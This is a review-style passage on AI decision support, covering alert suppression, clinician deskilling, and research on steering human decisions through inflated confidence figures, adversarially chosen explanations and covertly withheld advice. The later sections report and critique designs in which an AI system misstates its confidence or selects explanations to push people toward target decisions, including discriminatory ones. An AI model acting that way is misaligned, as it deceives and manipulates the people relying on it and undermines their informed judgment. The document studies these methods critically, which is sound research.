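*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an overridden alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to continue, so an override isn't necessarily a mistake or a sign of fatigue. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* reports that prescribers judged most of their overrides of allergy alerts appropriate. An alert that is often overridden may still be useful. If an alert takes 10 seconds to read and prevents serious harm once in every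 500 times it appears, reading it takes clinicians about 83 minutes for each patient it protects, which may well be worthwhile.

A system can reduce the number of alerts by predicting which ones clinicians will override and hiding those. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes a system by Lee and colleagues that learned from past overrides to predict whether clinicians would override an alert, with 91% to 96% accuracy. But if clinicians override 90% of alerts, a system that always predicts an override is 90% accurate. Lee and colleagues warned that some of the filtered alerts might be important.

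Sensitivity, the share of important alerts that the system still shows, is the more useful figure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts warn of real harm, and clinicians override 900 alerts, including 10 of those 20, because they have stopped reading carefully. A filter that predicts overrides perfectly would hide all 900, so its sensitivity would be only 50%. Hiding the 10 important alerts might do no immediate harm, because clinicians were already ignoring them. But if the filter had hidden only the other 890, clinicians would have seen just 110 alerts and might have started reading them carefully again.

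A safer approach is to look for evidence that the alert is wrong. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses records showing that a patient has already tolerated a drug. If someone with a recorded penicillin allergy has since taken a related antibiotic without a reaction, the warning is probably false, regardless of how clinicians usually respond to it. A prototype called HELIOT combines such evidence with written descriptions of past reactions and the ingredients of each medicine. According to *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, HELIOT had higher precision and recall (also called sensitivity) than conventional rules, but it was tested on synthetic patients.

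A limited search found no prospective trial from 2025 or 2026 that recorded both the sensitivity of learned alert suppression and the harmful misses, though one may exist. It found only retrospective, simulated and single-site studies. A hospital could measure the misses safely by running the filter in the background while clinicians still see every alert, and having pharmacists review the ones it would have hidden. To find out whether clinicians pay more attention to the remaining alerts, the hospital would have to hide some.

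## Accuracy now against skill later

The tests of code filters and clinical alerts measured how people work while the software is running. Advice can also change what people can do without it. A doctor who sees the AI's reading of every scan gets less practice at reading scans herself, so the advice that makes her diagnoses most accurate today may leave her less skilled next year. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the decline of a clinician's existing skills because automation reduces independent practice. A trainee may never acquire those skills in the first place.

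Advice can also teach people if they find out whether it was right and can see the reason for it. A doctor who struggles with a case alone may get it wrong but learn from the mistake. A policy that counts only current accuracy ignores both effects. The evidence from earlier experiments is thin. Noti and Chen saw signs that people learned as they worked, but Buçinca and colleagues' learning policy taught people no more than constant advice did.

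### Choosing what to show someone who is learning

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) studies software that chooses which facts a person considers but leaves the prediction to her. For example, it might choose which tests a doctor runs before she estimates a patient's risk of infection. The software has the correct weight for each result, while the doctor relies on her own, partly mistaken beliefs about how much each one matters.

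Let $a_i$ be the true weight of test $i$ and $h_i$ the weight the doctor gives it. If the test results are independent, have been put on a common scale, and the doctor is right about the average risk, her expected squared error with a set of tests $A$ is

$$\sum_{i\in A}(h_i-a_i)^2+\sum_{i\notin A}a_i^2$$

Leaving out a test loses the information in it, and including it adds an error if the doctor misreads it. Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests:

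| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if left out | Error if included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the best choice is tests 2 and 3, with a total error of 0.0925. Adding test 1 raises the error to 0.2525, which is worse than running no tests (0.14). Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor gives it far too much weight.

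She can only learn what test 1 means by using it. Suppose one use of a test is enough to correct her. If the software always picks all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterwards. If it always picks tests 2 and 3, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each one after that. Over two patients, leaving out test 1 gives the lower total error, 0.1825 against 0.2525. Over three, the total is 0.2725 without test 1 and still 0.2525 with it, so teaching her reduces the total error.

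The designer's patience is a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and an error $t$ patients from now counts $\delta^t$ times as much as an error today. It can also stand for the chance that the doctor will see another patient with this software. If each use of a test multiplies the gap between her weight and the true one by $w$, and there is no limit on the number of tests, a test is worth including when

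$$\frac{a_i^2}{1-\delta}>\frac{(a_i-h_{i,0})^2}{1-\delta w^2}$$

where $h_{i,0}$ is her weight at the start. For test 1, this gives:

| What each use does to her error about test 1 | Patience needed | Equivalent expected number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Removes it completely | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| Halves it | 0.70 | 3.4 |
| Reduces it by a tenth | 0.90 | 10 |

Noti and colleagues prove that there is always a best plan that shows the same set of facts in every case. Starting with easy tests has no advantage, because postponing the harder ones delays their benefits as well as their drawbacks. They also prove that the best set never becomes less informative as the designer becomes more patient or the person learns faster. A patient enough designer picks the most informative facts that the budget allows.

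These results depend on the assumption that people eventually learn the meaning of anything they use often enough. Without it, a less informative test can reduce error more in the long run. Suppose the doctor can run only one test per patient. Test A has a true weight of 1, but she always uses a weight of 0.4 because she never gets the feedback that would correct her. Test B has a true weight of 0.9, and she uses a weight of 0.1 at first but learns the right one after one use. Test A reduces her squared error by 0.64 for every patient. Test B reduces it by only 0.17 for the first patient, but by 0.81 for each later one. The total reduction is larger with test A after three patients (1.92 against 1.79), but larger with test B after four (2.60 against 2.56).

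The model also assumes that learning about one test doesn't help with another. If it did help, a course that began with easy tests might be best after all. The modeled doctor never forgets, so the model covers skills that people fail to acquire but not skills they lose. Noti and colleagues did not test the model on people.

### How fast someone could learn when to trust the AI

Doctors also have to learn how to interpret an AI's stated confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, analyse how many cases this takes. In their model, a doctor starts with her own confidence that a patient needs treatment, sees the AI's confidence, and then decides whether to treat. She always finds out afterwards which choice was right.

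Suppose she has four levels of confidence and the AI has 13. She may then have to learn the right decision separately for each of 52 combinations. Her regret is the total benefit she loses compared with someone who knew all 52 decisions from the start. If $|H|$ is the number of human confidence levels, $|B|$ the number of AI levels and $T$ the number of cases, then for any method of learning there is some task on which the expected regret is at least of the order

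$$\sqrt{|H|\,|B|\,T}$$

In the worst case, if an AI reports its confidence in twice as many levels, the decision-maker needs twice as many cases to reach the same average loss per case.

Learning is easier if the two kinds of confidence are aligned, meaning that the need for treatment never becomes less likely when either the doctor's confidence or the AI's goes up. She then needs only one cut-off for each level of her own confidence. When she is fairly sure that a patient needs treatment, she might treat if the AI's probability is above 30%, and when she is doubtful, only if it is above 80%. She has four cut-offs to learn instead of 52 decisions, and each outcome tells her something about every possible cut-off at that level. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an algorithm that learns this way, with an expected regret of at most the order of

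$$\sqrt{|H|\,T\log T}$$

The number of AI confidence levels no longer matters. If the number of human levels, $|H|$, is small enough relative to the number of cases, it doesn't matter either.

An AI's confidence can be well calibrated over all patients but not aligned with the doctor's. Among the patients the doctor is already worried about, those with an AI score of 70% might need treatment less often than those with a score of 50%. A doctor who trusts higher scores more would then make the wrong decision for some of them, no matter how long she practised.

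The researchers replayed data from two earlier studies, a card game with 703 participants and a set of 15,063 judgements by 471 people about paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes. Alignment was imperfect in all of these tasks. The algorithm that assumed alignment still had lower regret than one that learned each combination separately, except on the income task, where the true answer did not become steadily more likely as the AI's confidence rose.

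The learner in these replays was software with a perfect memory of past cases. The proofs show how much there is to learn, but nobody measured how fast people learn it. The proofs also don't cover decisions such as lending, where the outcome stays hidden if the bank refuses the loan. Still, they suggest that a designer could try adjusting the AI's confidence to fit the user's. That requires records of how confident the user was and what happened afterwards.

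### Does feedback help people use AI?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, a version of the reanalysis of 74 papers described earlier, compared experimental conditions with and without feedback on the right answers. Their measure of synergy, again in Hedges' *g*, is positive when the person and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone:

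| Conditions | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can check whether the AI was right. The idea is plausible, but only 24 of the 172 results with explanations also had feedback. The link is also only a correlation, and researchers who give feedback may choose different tasks or recruit more motivated people. The pattern remained when the analysis included other study characteristics one at a time, but differences that nobody recorded could still explain it.

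The comparison may also understate learning, because most papers report only an average over the whole session. Someone who improves from 60% to 80% correct averages about 70%. In three studies with trial-by-trial data, people learned to side with the AI when it was better, but only if they had informative signals.

Even a perfect version of this analysis would not show how people's own skill changes, because synergy measures what they achieve with the AI. Someone can become very good at using an adviser while getting worse at doing the task alone.

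### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI detection software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then did some examinations with AI and some without, depending on the date (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The researchers looked only at examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0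 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the drop, because anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The share of women among the patients fell from 62% to 55%, but this should have raised the detection rate, since men were more likely to have adenomas. Other changes could have lowered it. Zhou notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly.

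A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. These are the shares that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
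| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI (odds ratio 1.43, interval 1.11 to 1.84). After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. This is weak evidence that the doctors kept their skills. The interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall of roughly 5 points, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group also gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues mention the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unaided detection. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* nonetheless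 calls that result a "reassuring signal".

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians, who found no more polyps with AI than without it, may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

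If the drop in the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate was real, it is evidence against the idea that selective advice will protect skills, because those doctors had regular practice without AI.

### An experiment with school pupils

Random assignment gives much stronger evidence about cause. Bastani and colleagues used it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Some classes practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their usual books and notes.

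Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils with no AI, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. All the pupils then took an exam without help. The ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the pupils who had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as those pupils.

Because the researchers assigned classes at random, the chatbot probably caused the lower exam scores. The pupils were learning new material, so the experiment shows that help can keep people from acquiring a skill, but not whether experienced doctors lose one they already have. Pupils who used the tutor did far better during practice but had no advantage on the exam, so how well people do while using a teaching tool can be a misleading measure of how much they learn from it.

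### Whose horizon counts

In Noti and colleagues' model, whoever deploys the software decides how much weight to give later skill relative to immediate accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues faced the same choice when they set the weight on learning in their reward. Data can help predict the effects of each setting, but can't settle whose interests should come first.

In the example with three tests, the first patient would want tests 2 and 3. Adding test 1 nearly triples the expected error in their case, and only later patients benefit. A hospital that expects to employ the doctor for 20 years would add test 1 immediately. One that hires her for a week might not, even though she will treat patients elsewhere for decades and may value her skill for its own sake. A software company could profit if she never learned to work without its product.

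It is also unclear how much unaided skill a doctor needs. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise one part of a task less may simply be shifting their attention to other parts. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off.

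Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, or 8 points. If using it also lowers unaided detection by 6 points, as in Poland, then by a rough calculation average detection still rises when the AI is on for more than about 43% of examinations. A hospital that uses it for 95% gains about 7 points overall, but a patient examined with the AI switched off for practice has a 14-point lower chance of having an adenoma found than one examined with it on.

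The benefit may be smaller than 8 points, though. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues point out that many observational studies found no benefit from AI. They also suggest that doctors in the trials' control groups may have been deskilled, which would exaggerate the AI's advantage. If AI doesn't help experienced doctors find more, as in Norway, nothing offsets any loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as "hypothesis-generating", so neither number is certain enough to decide a hospital's policy.

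Practice on old cases with known outcomes avoids much of the conflict, because the doctor's mistakes don't harm any patients. She could learn what test 1 means from a hundred past cases before the software recommends it for a current patient. When doctors have to learn on current patients, a reasonable minimum is that no patient should get help that is expected to leave them worse off than no help. That rule would exclude test 1 for the first patient in the example.

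Beyond that minimum, the case for letting the employer or the software company choose alone is weak, because neither suffers all the consequences of lost skill. Hospitals already let trainees treat patients under supervision for the sake of future patients, and professional bodies help set the terms. Those bodies could also help set the terms for decision-support policies if designers published how much weight they give to learning. The choice is easier for a school, because the exercise is meant to build the pupil's later ability and nobody else depends on today's answer.

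## Changing the advice itself to move the decision

Most of the policies described so far choose when advice appears or how much of it a person sees, without changing the recommendation. A designer who can predict how people react to advice can also change its content. The mildest way is to train the model differently, while more drastic methods report something other than the model's actual output.

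### Training a model for the person who uses it

Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible over all cases. If people ignore its advice on some of them, accuracy there is wasted. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out which cases count. In their setup, a person either accepts the recommendation or solves the case herself, at a cost in effort of $\lambda$. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses $\beta$. If she is right with probability $a$ when she solves a case, and believes the model's stated confidence, she should accept when that confidence is at least

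$$a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 1, someone who never errs accepts the model's answer when the model's confidence is at least 75%. Below that, she does the work herself, so the answer makes no difference.

Bansal and colleagues retrained models to maximise the expected payoff of this arrangement. The new models typically made more predictions above the threshold and lost accuracy below it. On a dataset of hospital deaths, a linear model's expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while its accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points.

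However, the payoff from the actual decisions fell from 0.800 to 0.765. It also fell on the other three real datasets, for both types of model tested. The expected payoff depends on the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Raising that probability from 80% to 95% lifts the expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.9, but the actual payoff stays the same because the person accepts the right answer either way. On one credit dataset, the retrained model had low confidence in every case, so the person made all the decisions. The payoff there was 0.50, compared with 0.575 for the ordinary model. No people took part in these tests.

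Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, had more success, and with real users. They assume that a person follows the AI only when her confidence in her own answer, $C$, is below some threshold. The threshold varies, and $F(C)$ is the probability that it lies below $C$. A training case then deserves the weight

$$w=1-F(C)$$

which is the probability that she will use the advice. If every threshold is equally likely, a photograph that people recognise with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.1, and one they recognise with 40% confidence gets 0.6.

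In the experiment, 130 people each classified 18 photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds, with help from either a standard model or a weighted one:

| Photographs | People alone | Standard model alone | Weighted model alone | People with standard model | People with weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

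The figures for people alone come from a separate pilot study with different photographs. The weighted model was less accurate overall, but people did 7 points better with it (p < 0.001). They evidently rejected much of its bad advice about objects, where they trusted their own judgment.

The result depends on that self-assurance, because someone who accepted every recommendation would do 6 points worse with the weighted model than with the standard one. Mahmood and colleagues also stopped training both models early, at roughly human accuracy, because a fully trained model would have left people little to add. The method therefore looks most useful where developers can't build a model much more accurate than its users.

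### Agreeing with people so that they will listen

A model trained on cases where people do poorly will often contradict them on cases where they feel sure, and they may stop listening to it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) builds this effect into a model of reliance. In that model, a person keeps her own answer when she is sure. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with a probability equal to the rate at which it agrees with her on the cases where she is sure.

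Suppose a model contradicts a doctor on 40% of the cases she is sure about, so she follows it on only 60% of the cases she is unsure about. If she would get half of the unsure cases right alone and the model gets 80% right, her accuracy on them is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%. If the model instead repeated her own answer whenever she was sure, she would follow it on every unsure case and her accuracy on them would rise to 80%, even though the repeated answers add no new information.

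Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a single model can't be best at both jobs. As it gets closer to perfect agreement, each further gain in agreement costs more accuracy on the cases where the person needs help. They therefore train two models. The aligned model predicts what people will answer when they are sure, and the complementary model predicts the right answer when they are not. Ideally, the software would choose between them according to how sure the person is, but it can't observe that. Their "Rational Routing Shortcut" shows the answer of whichever model is more confident:

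$$m(x)=\begin{cases}m_a(x)&\text{if } C_a(x)\ge C_c(x)\\ m_c(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $m_a$ and $m_c$ are the aligned and complementary models' answers, and $C_a$ and $C_c$ are the models' confidences. When the aligned model's answer is selected, the "recommendation" is a prediction of the person's own opinion.

If each model's confidence is within $\varepsilon$ of its true success rate, the shortcut is guaranteed to lose at most $\varepsilon$ in accuracy compared with the ideal choice. But the proof also assumes most of what a designer would want to find out, namely that the aligned model is the more confident one whenever the person is sure, and that showing its answer in other cases does little harm.

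A further theorem gives a minimum for how much two models improve on one. The reduction in average loss is at least

$$\frac{(2\alpha-1)\,\mu\,p(1-p)\,D^2}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the person's accuracy when sure, $p$ is the share of cases where she is sure, $D$ is the distance between the two models' parameters, and $\mu$ measures how quickly the loss grows as a model moves away from its best settings. With $p$ at 0.5, the minimum is almost three times as large as with $p$ at 0.9. It vanishes if the person is no better than a coin flip when she feels sure. The theorem covers simple models with a single best solution, which excludes the neural networks in the main test.

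That test used the same set of objects and dogs, but no live users. Amin and colleagues simulated each decision from recorded human answers and their own reliance model:

| Model | Model alone | Simulated person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Complementary only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for joint accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models with the shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

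The simulated person scored 65.1% alone. Much of the two-model system's apparently large improvement on that score may come from better advice instead of greater trust, because the system by itself was also 13 points more accurate than the standard model. The researchers had stopped training the networks at around 65% accuracy, and two networks that specialise in different photographs can easily outperform one. A fairer test would compare the system with a single model that is also right 83% of the time.

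The simulation may also predict real people's behavior poorly. In the simulation, the complementary model alone beat the standard one by less than 1 point, whereas Mahmood and colleagues measured a 7-point lead for a similar model with live users.

### Reporting more confidence than the model has

People often give good advice too little weight. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to correct for this by exaggerating the AI's confidence. Let $A$ be the log odds of the AI's probability, which is zero at 50% and positive above it. The software shows

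$$g(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

The displayed confidence equals the true confidence when $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0. A larger $\alpha$ stretches the scale and a larger $\beta$ raises the lowest confidence that can appear, but neither changes the recommended answer. With both at 1, a true confidence of 51% appears as 74%, 60% appears as 80%, and 80% appears as 92%.

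Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a behaviour model to about 7,900 decisions in which people answered, saw advice and then could revise their answer. The model predicts whether a person will change their answer, which happened about half the time, and by how much. The researchers then searched for the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that gave the best predicted final answers. In simulation, the adjusted confidence raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

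They tested the same adjustment on new American participants in four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. It improved accuracy in nearly all of them. British participants then did two of the tasks, with 50 people in each. Those who saw the exaggerated figures scored 5.2 points higher overall than those who saw the true ones (8.5 points higher on paintings and 1.7 on cities). Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

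The painting task favoured exaggeration because the advice was right on 90% of the paintings, while people alone were right on 64%. Almost anything that made people follow the advice more would have helped. The gains were smaller on sarcasm and incomes, where the advice was less accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

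Exaggeration can also do harm. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that both overconfident and underconfident AI made joint decisions worse. People assumed the stated confidence was accurate, so they accepted too much wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected too much correct advice from the underconfident AI. The two findings are compatible if exaggeration helps only people who would otherwise neglect good advice.

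A false confidence figure may also affect how people judge themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and the effect could persist after they stopped working with the AI. An exaggerated figure might therefore leave people too sure of decisions they later make alone.

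### Explanations chosen for their effect

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, altered the reasons people saw for an AI's recommendation. Many decision aids show how much each fact about a case counted for or against the AI's answer. Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people responded to such explanations, then trained a model that predicted their decisions correctly 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They used the model to choose explanations that would make a target decision more likely. The recommendation stayed the same, and the altered explanation still had to support it.

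The four tasks were to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a text was politically biased or toxic. In one experiment, the target was the best available estimate of the right answer, made by combining people's independent judgements with the AI's. The altered explanations significantly improved accuracy on income, reoffending and political bias compared with two standard kinds of explanation. They made no significant difference on toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

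In the other experiment, Li and Yin played an adversary who wanted people to discriminate. When people predicted incomes, the target decision was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. When they predicted reoffending, it was "yes" for every black defendant and "no" for every white one. Li and Yin measured fairness by the gaps between groups in false positives, such as predicting that someone will reoffend when they won't, and in false negatives.

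| Task | Groups | Significant effect of the adversarial explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes | Men and women | Larger gap in false positives (p < 0.05) |
| Reoffending | Black and white defendants | Larger gap in false positives (p < 0.05) |
| Biased texts | Democratic and Republican texts | Larger gap in false negatives (p < 0.01) |
| Toxic texts | Texts about black and white people | None at the 5% level (false positives, p < 0.1) |

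People in every group saw AI predictions from the same models, so the explanations probably caused the differences.

Participants didn't seem to notice that the explanations had been altered. In both experiments, they rated them about the same as ordinary ones for transparency, usefulness, clarity and trust. This evidence is indirect, because nobody asked participants whether the explanations looked wrong. Each participant also saw only one kind of explanation, although real users would usually have nothing to compare them with either.

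### Why the same method serves both ends

Li and Yin used the same behaviour models and search in both experiments and changed only the target. With this method and the others, predictions of how people will react are equally useful whoever picks the target. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose the exaggeration that brought people closest to the truth, but the same search could find the exaggeration that sells the most insurance.

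An adversary may not need to control the AI model either. Li and Yin's software altered explanations without access to it, using only the behaviour model, which was trained on records of people's reactions. Li and Yin therefore argue that companies should protect such records from misuse.

The answer the software steers people toward is sometimes wrong, even when it is chosen with good intentions. If the best available estimate is right 85% of the time, in the other 15% of cases the software picks the explanation most likely to convince the person of a wrong answer. An ordinary explanation might have exposed the mistake, for example by showing that the AI had ignored an important fact. Even if altering advice improves decisions, that doesn't settle whether it is acceptable for a designer to do it.

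### What happens when users learn to discount

Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but never told them whether any particular answer was right. They therefore had little chance to discover the exaggeration, and the researchers leave its effect over time to future work.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, show that people can quickly learn to adjust for inflated confidence. They asked 200 people to judge, from an AI's stated confidence alone, whether its answer was right, and gave feedback after each of 50 rounds. One group saw confidence that was one unit higher in log odds than the standard group saw, the same shift that turned 60% into 80% above. This group's judgments were correct 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten, about the same as the standard group's 86%.

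Someone who has learned that "80%" means 60% will act as she would have if the display had said 60%, so exaggerating no longer helps. She may even end up with less information. If the display rounds to the nearest 10%, an unexaggerated scale from 50% to 100% has six levels, but the exaggerated one has only four because it starts at 73%. In Agarwal and colleagues' calculation for fact-checking, exaggeration likewise raised accuracy only until people learned to discount it.

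Users will usually learn more slowly than the laboratory participants, who only had to judge the AI and got immediate feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people matched their reliance to an adviser's quality only when they got explicit feedback on the right answers. Without it, an exaggeration could keep influencing users for a long time, whether it helps or harms them. Explaining the problem to users may not solve it, since the 2024 study of miscalibrated confidence found that transparency had mixed effects.

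People can discount a constant exaggeration, but a policy that adapts to each person's predicted reaction would keep changing its size. Suppose the software accurately reports 80% confidence when it predicts that a doctor will accept its advice, but raises 60% to 80% when it predicts that she will resist. If both kinds of case are equally common, she can learn that advice marked 80% is right 70% of the time on average. But she can't tell the two kinds apart, so she would trust the accurate figures too little and the inflated ones too much.

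## The line between informing and steering

Inflated confidence figures are an obvious way to move a decision, but a policy that only shows or hides accurate recommendations can do it too. Steering means choosing what a person sees in order to produce a particular decision, whether or not she ends up better informed. Suppose software can display a case $x$ in several ways, has a reliance model that predicts the person's decision under each display $k$, and earns a reward when she makes a target decision $t(x)$. It will then choose

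$$k^*=\arg\max_k P(\text{decision}=t(x)\mid x,k)$$

The policy's reward doesn't measure what the doctor knows. If a fair summary of the evidence would lead her to the target decision 80% of the time and a slanted one would do so 85% of the time, the policy picks the slanted one. Often the most informative display is also the most effective, and then the policy does inform her, but an equally effective display that didn't inform her would earn the same reward.

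*Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) examines how much control such software could have. In one example, a loan manager underweights high probabilities because he acts on the square root of whatever odds he sees. When an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, or odds of 4 to 1, he acts as if the odds were only 2 to 1, or 67%. Software that has learned this pattern reports 94%, or 16 to 1, and he then acts on the correct figure.

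Xu and Dean prove that, under fairly general assumptions, software can learn someone's decision rule from past cases even if its advice in those cases was always truthful. A period of honest advice could therefore supply the data for later steering. But their model assumes that the software has exact information about the right decision and that the person has no information of her own. The software also cannot steer her to a decision outside the range she would accept, whatever it recommends.

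### What counts as manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion openly removes every acceptable option but one, so in both cases the person understands what is happening to her. Manipulation works because she doesn't understand how she is being influenced. It usually exploits a weakness, such as a cognitive bias, and is more worrying when tailored to an individual, but the only strict requirement is that the influence be intentionally hidden.

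Susser and colleagues argue that influence can be manipulative even when it leads to a good result. In one of their examples, you love martinis but agree that you shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Your friends know you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You stay sober and never learn why the articles appeared. Your friends manipulated you, even though you made what you consider the better decision. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, for example to save a kidnapping victim, but they count the loss of authorship over one's decision as a harm to weigh against the benefit.

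People don't need to understand every mechanism that affects them. Smokers can guess who put the graphic warnings on cigarette packets and roughly how the warnings work. Susser and colleagues would call the warnings hidden influence if the alcohol lobby had paid for them to turn smokers into drinkers. By the same standard, a doctor needs a roughly correct idea of what the software is designed to do, but she doesn't need to read its code.

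In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider software that influences people without its designers intending it. They describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if influencing people raises its reward in training, and intent if it acts on that incentive systematically. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues find problems with all four features and don't settle on a definition.

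Intent is usually hard to establish because a neural network's predictions about the world are hidden in its parameters. One set of criteria for intent, from Ashton, requires that the system had other options, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause that result, and benefits from it. A decision-support policy with a reliance model visibly meets all four. It has several displays to choose from, records the resulting decision, predicts the effect of each display, and earns a reward for reaching the target.

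The two accounts can disagree about unintended effects. Suppose a policy trained only for accuracy learns to conceal its advice from certain users, and nobody at the company notices. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because no one meant to hide anything, whereas Carroll and colleagues allow that it could be.

### Three ways to move a doctor's decision

On wrist scans, the doctor in the earlier example does worse with the model's advice than without it, so the software withholds it. If the hospital has told her that the software advises only on hips, nothing is hidden. If it hasn't, she may assume that the software checked the wrist and found no fracture. The omission then influences her in a way she can't detect, much as the articles did in the martini case, even if her decisions improve. The hospital can fix this by telling her the rule, and the policy works at least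 as well once she knows it.

Withholding correct advice because a clinician would reject it is harder to defend. Suppose the software detects a fracture, predicts a 10% chance that she would believe it, and withholds the advice to save her attention for later cases. If the model is right on 100 such scans, this policy loses about 10 correct diagnoses. Those patients are worse off than if the software always gave advice, but no worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. Carroll and colleagues describe the same difficulty with social media, where judging harm depends on what counts as the absence of the system.

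Withholding the advice also means the doctor never learns that the model was right, so she has no reason to start believing it. If a patient later complains, the logs will show that the software detected the fracture but withheld the finding because it predicted she would ignore it. Telling doctors about the rule wouldn't fully solve these problems, since a conscientious doctor would then ask to see all the advice.

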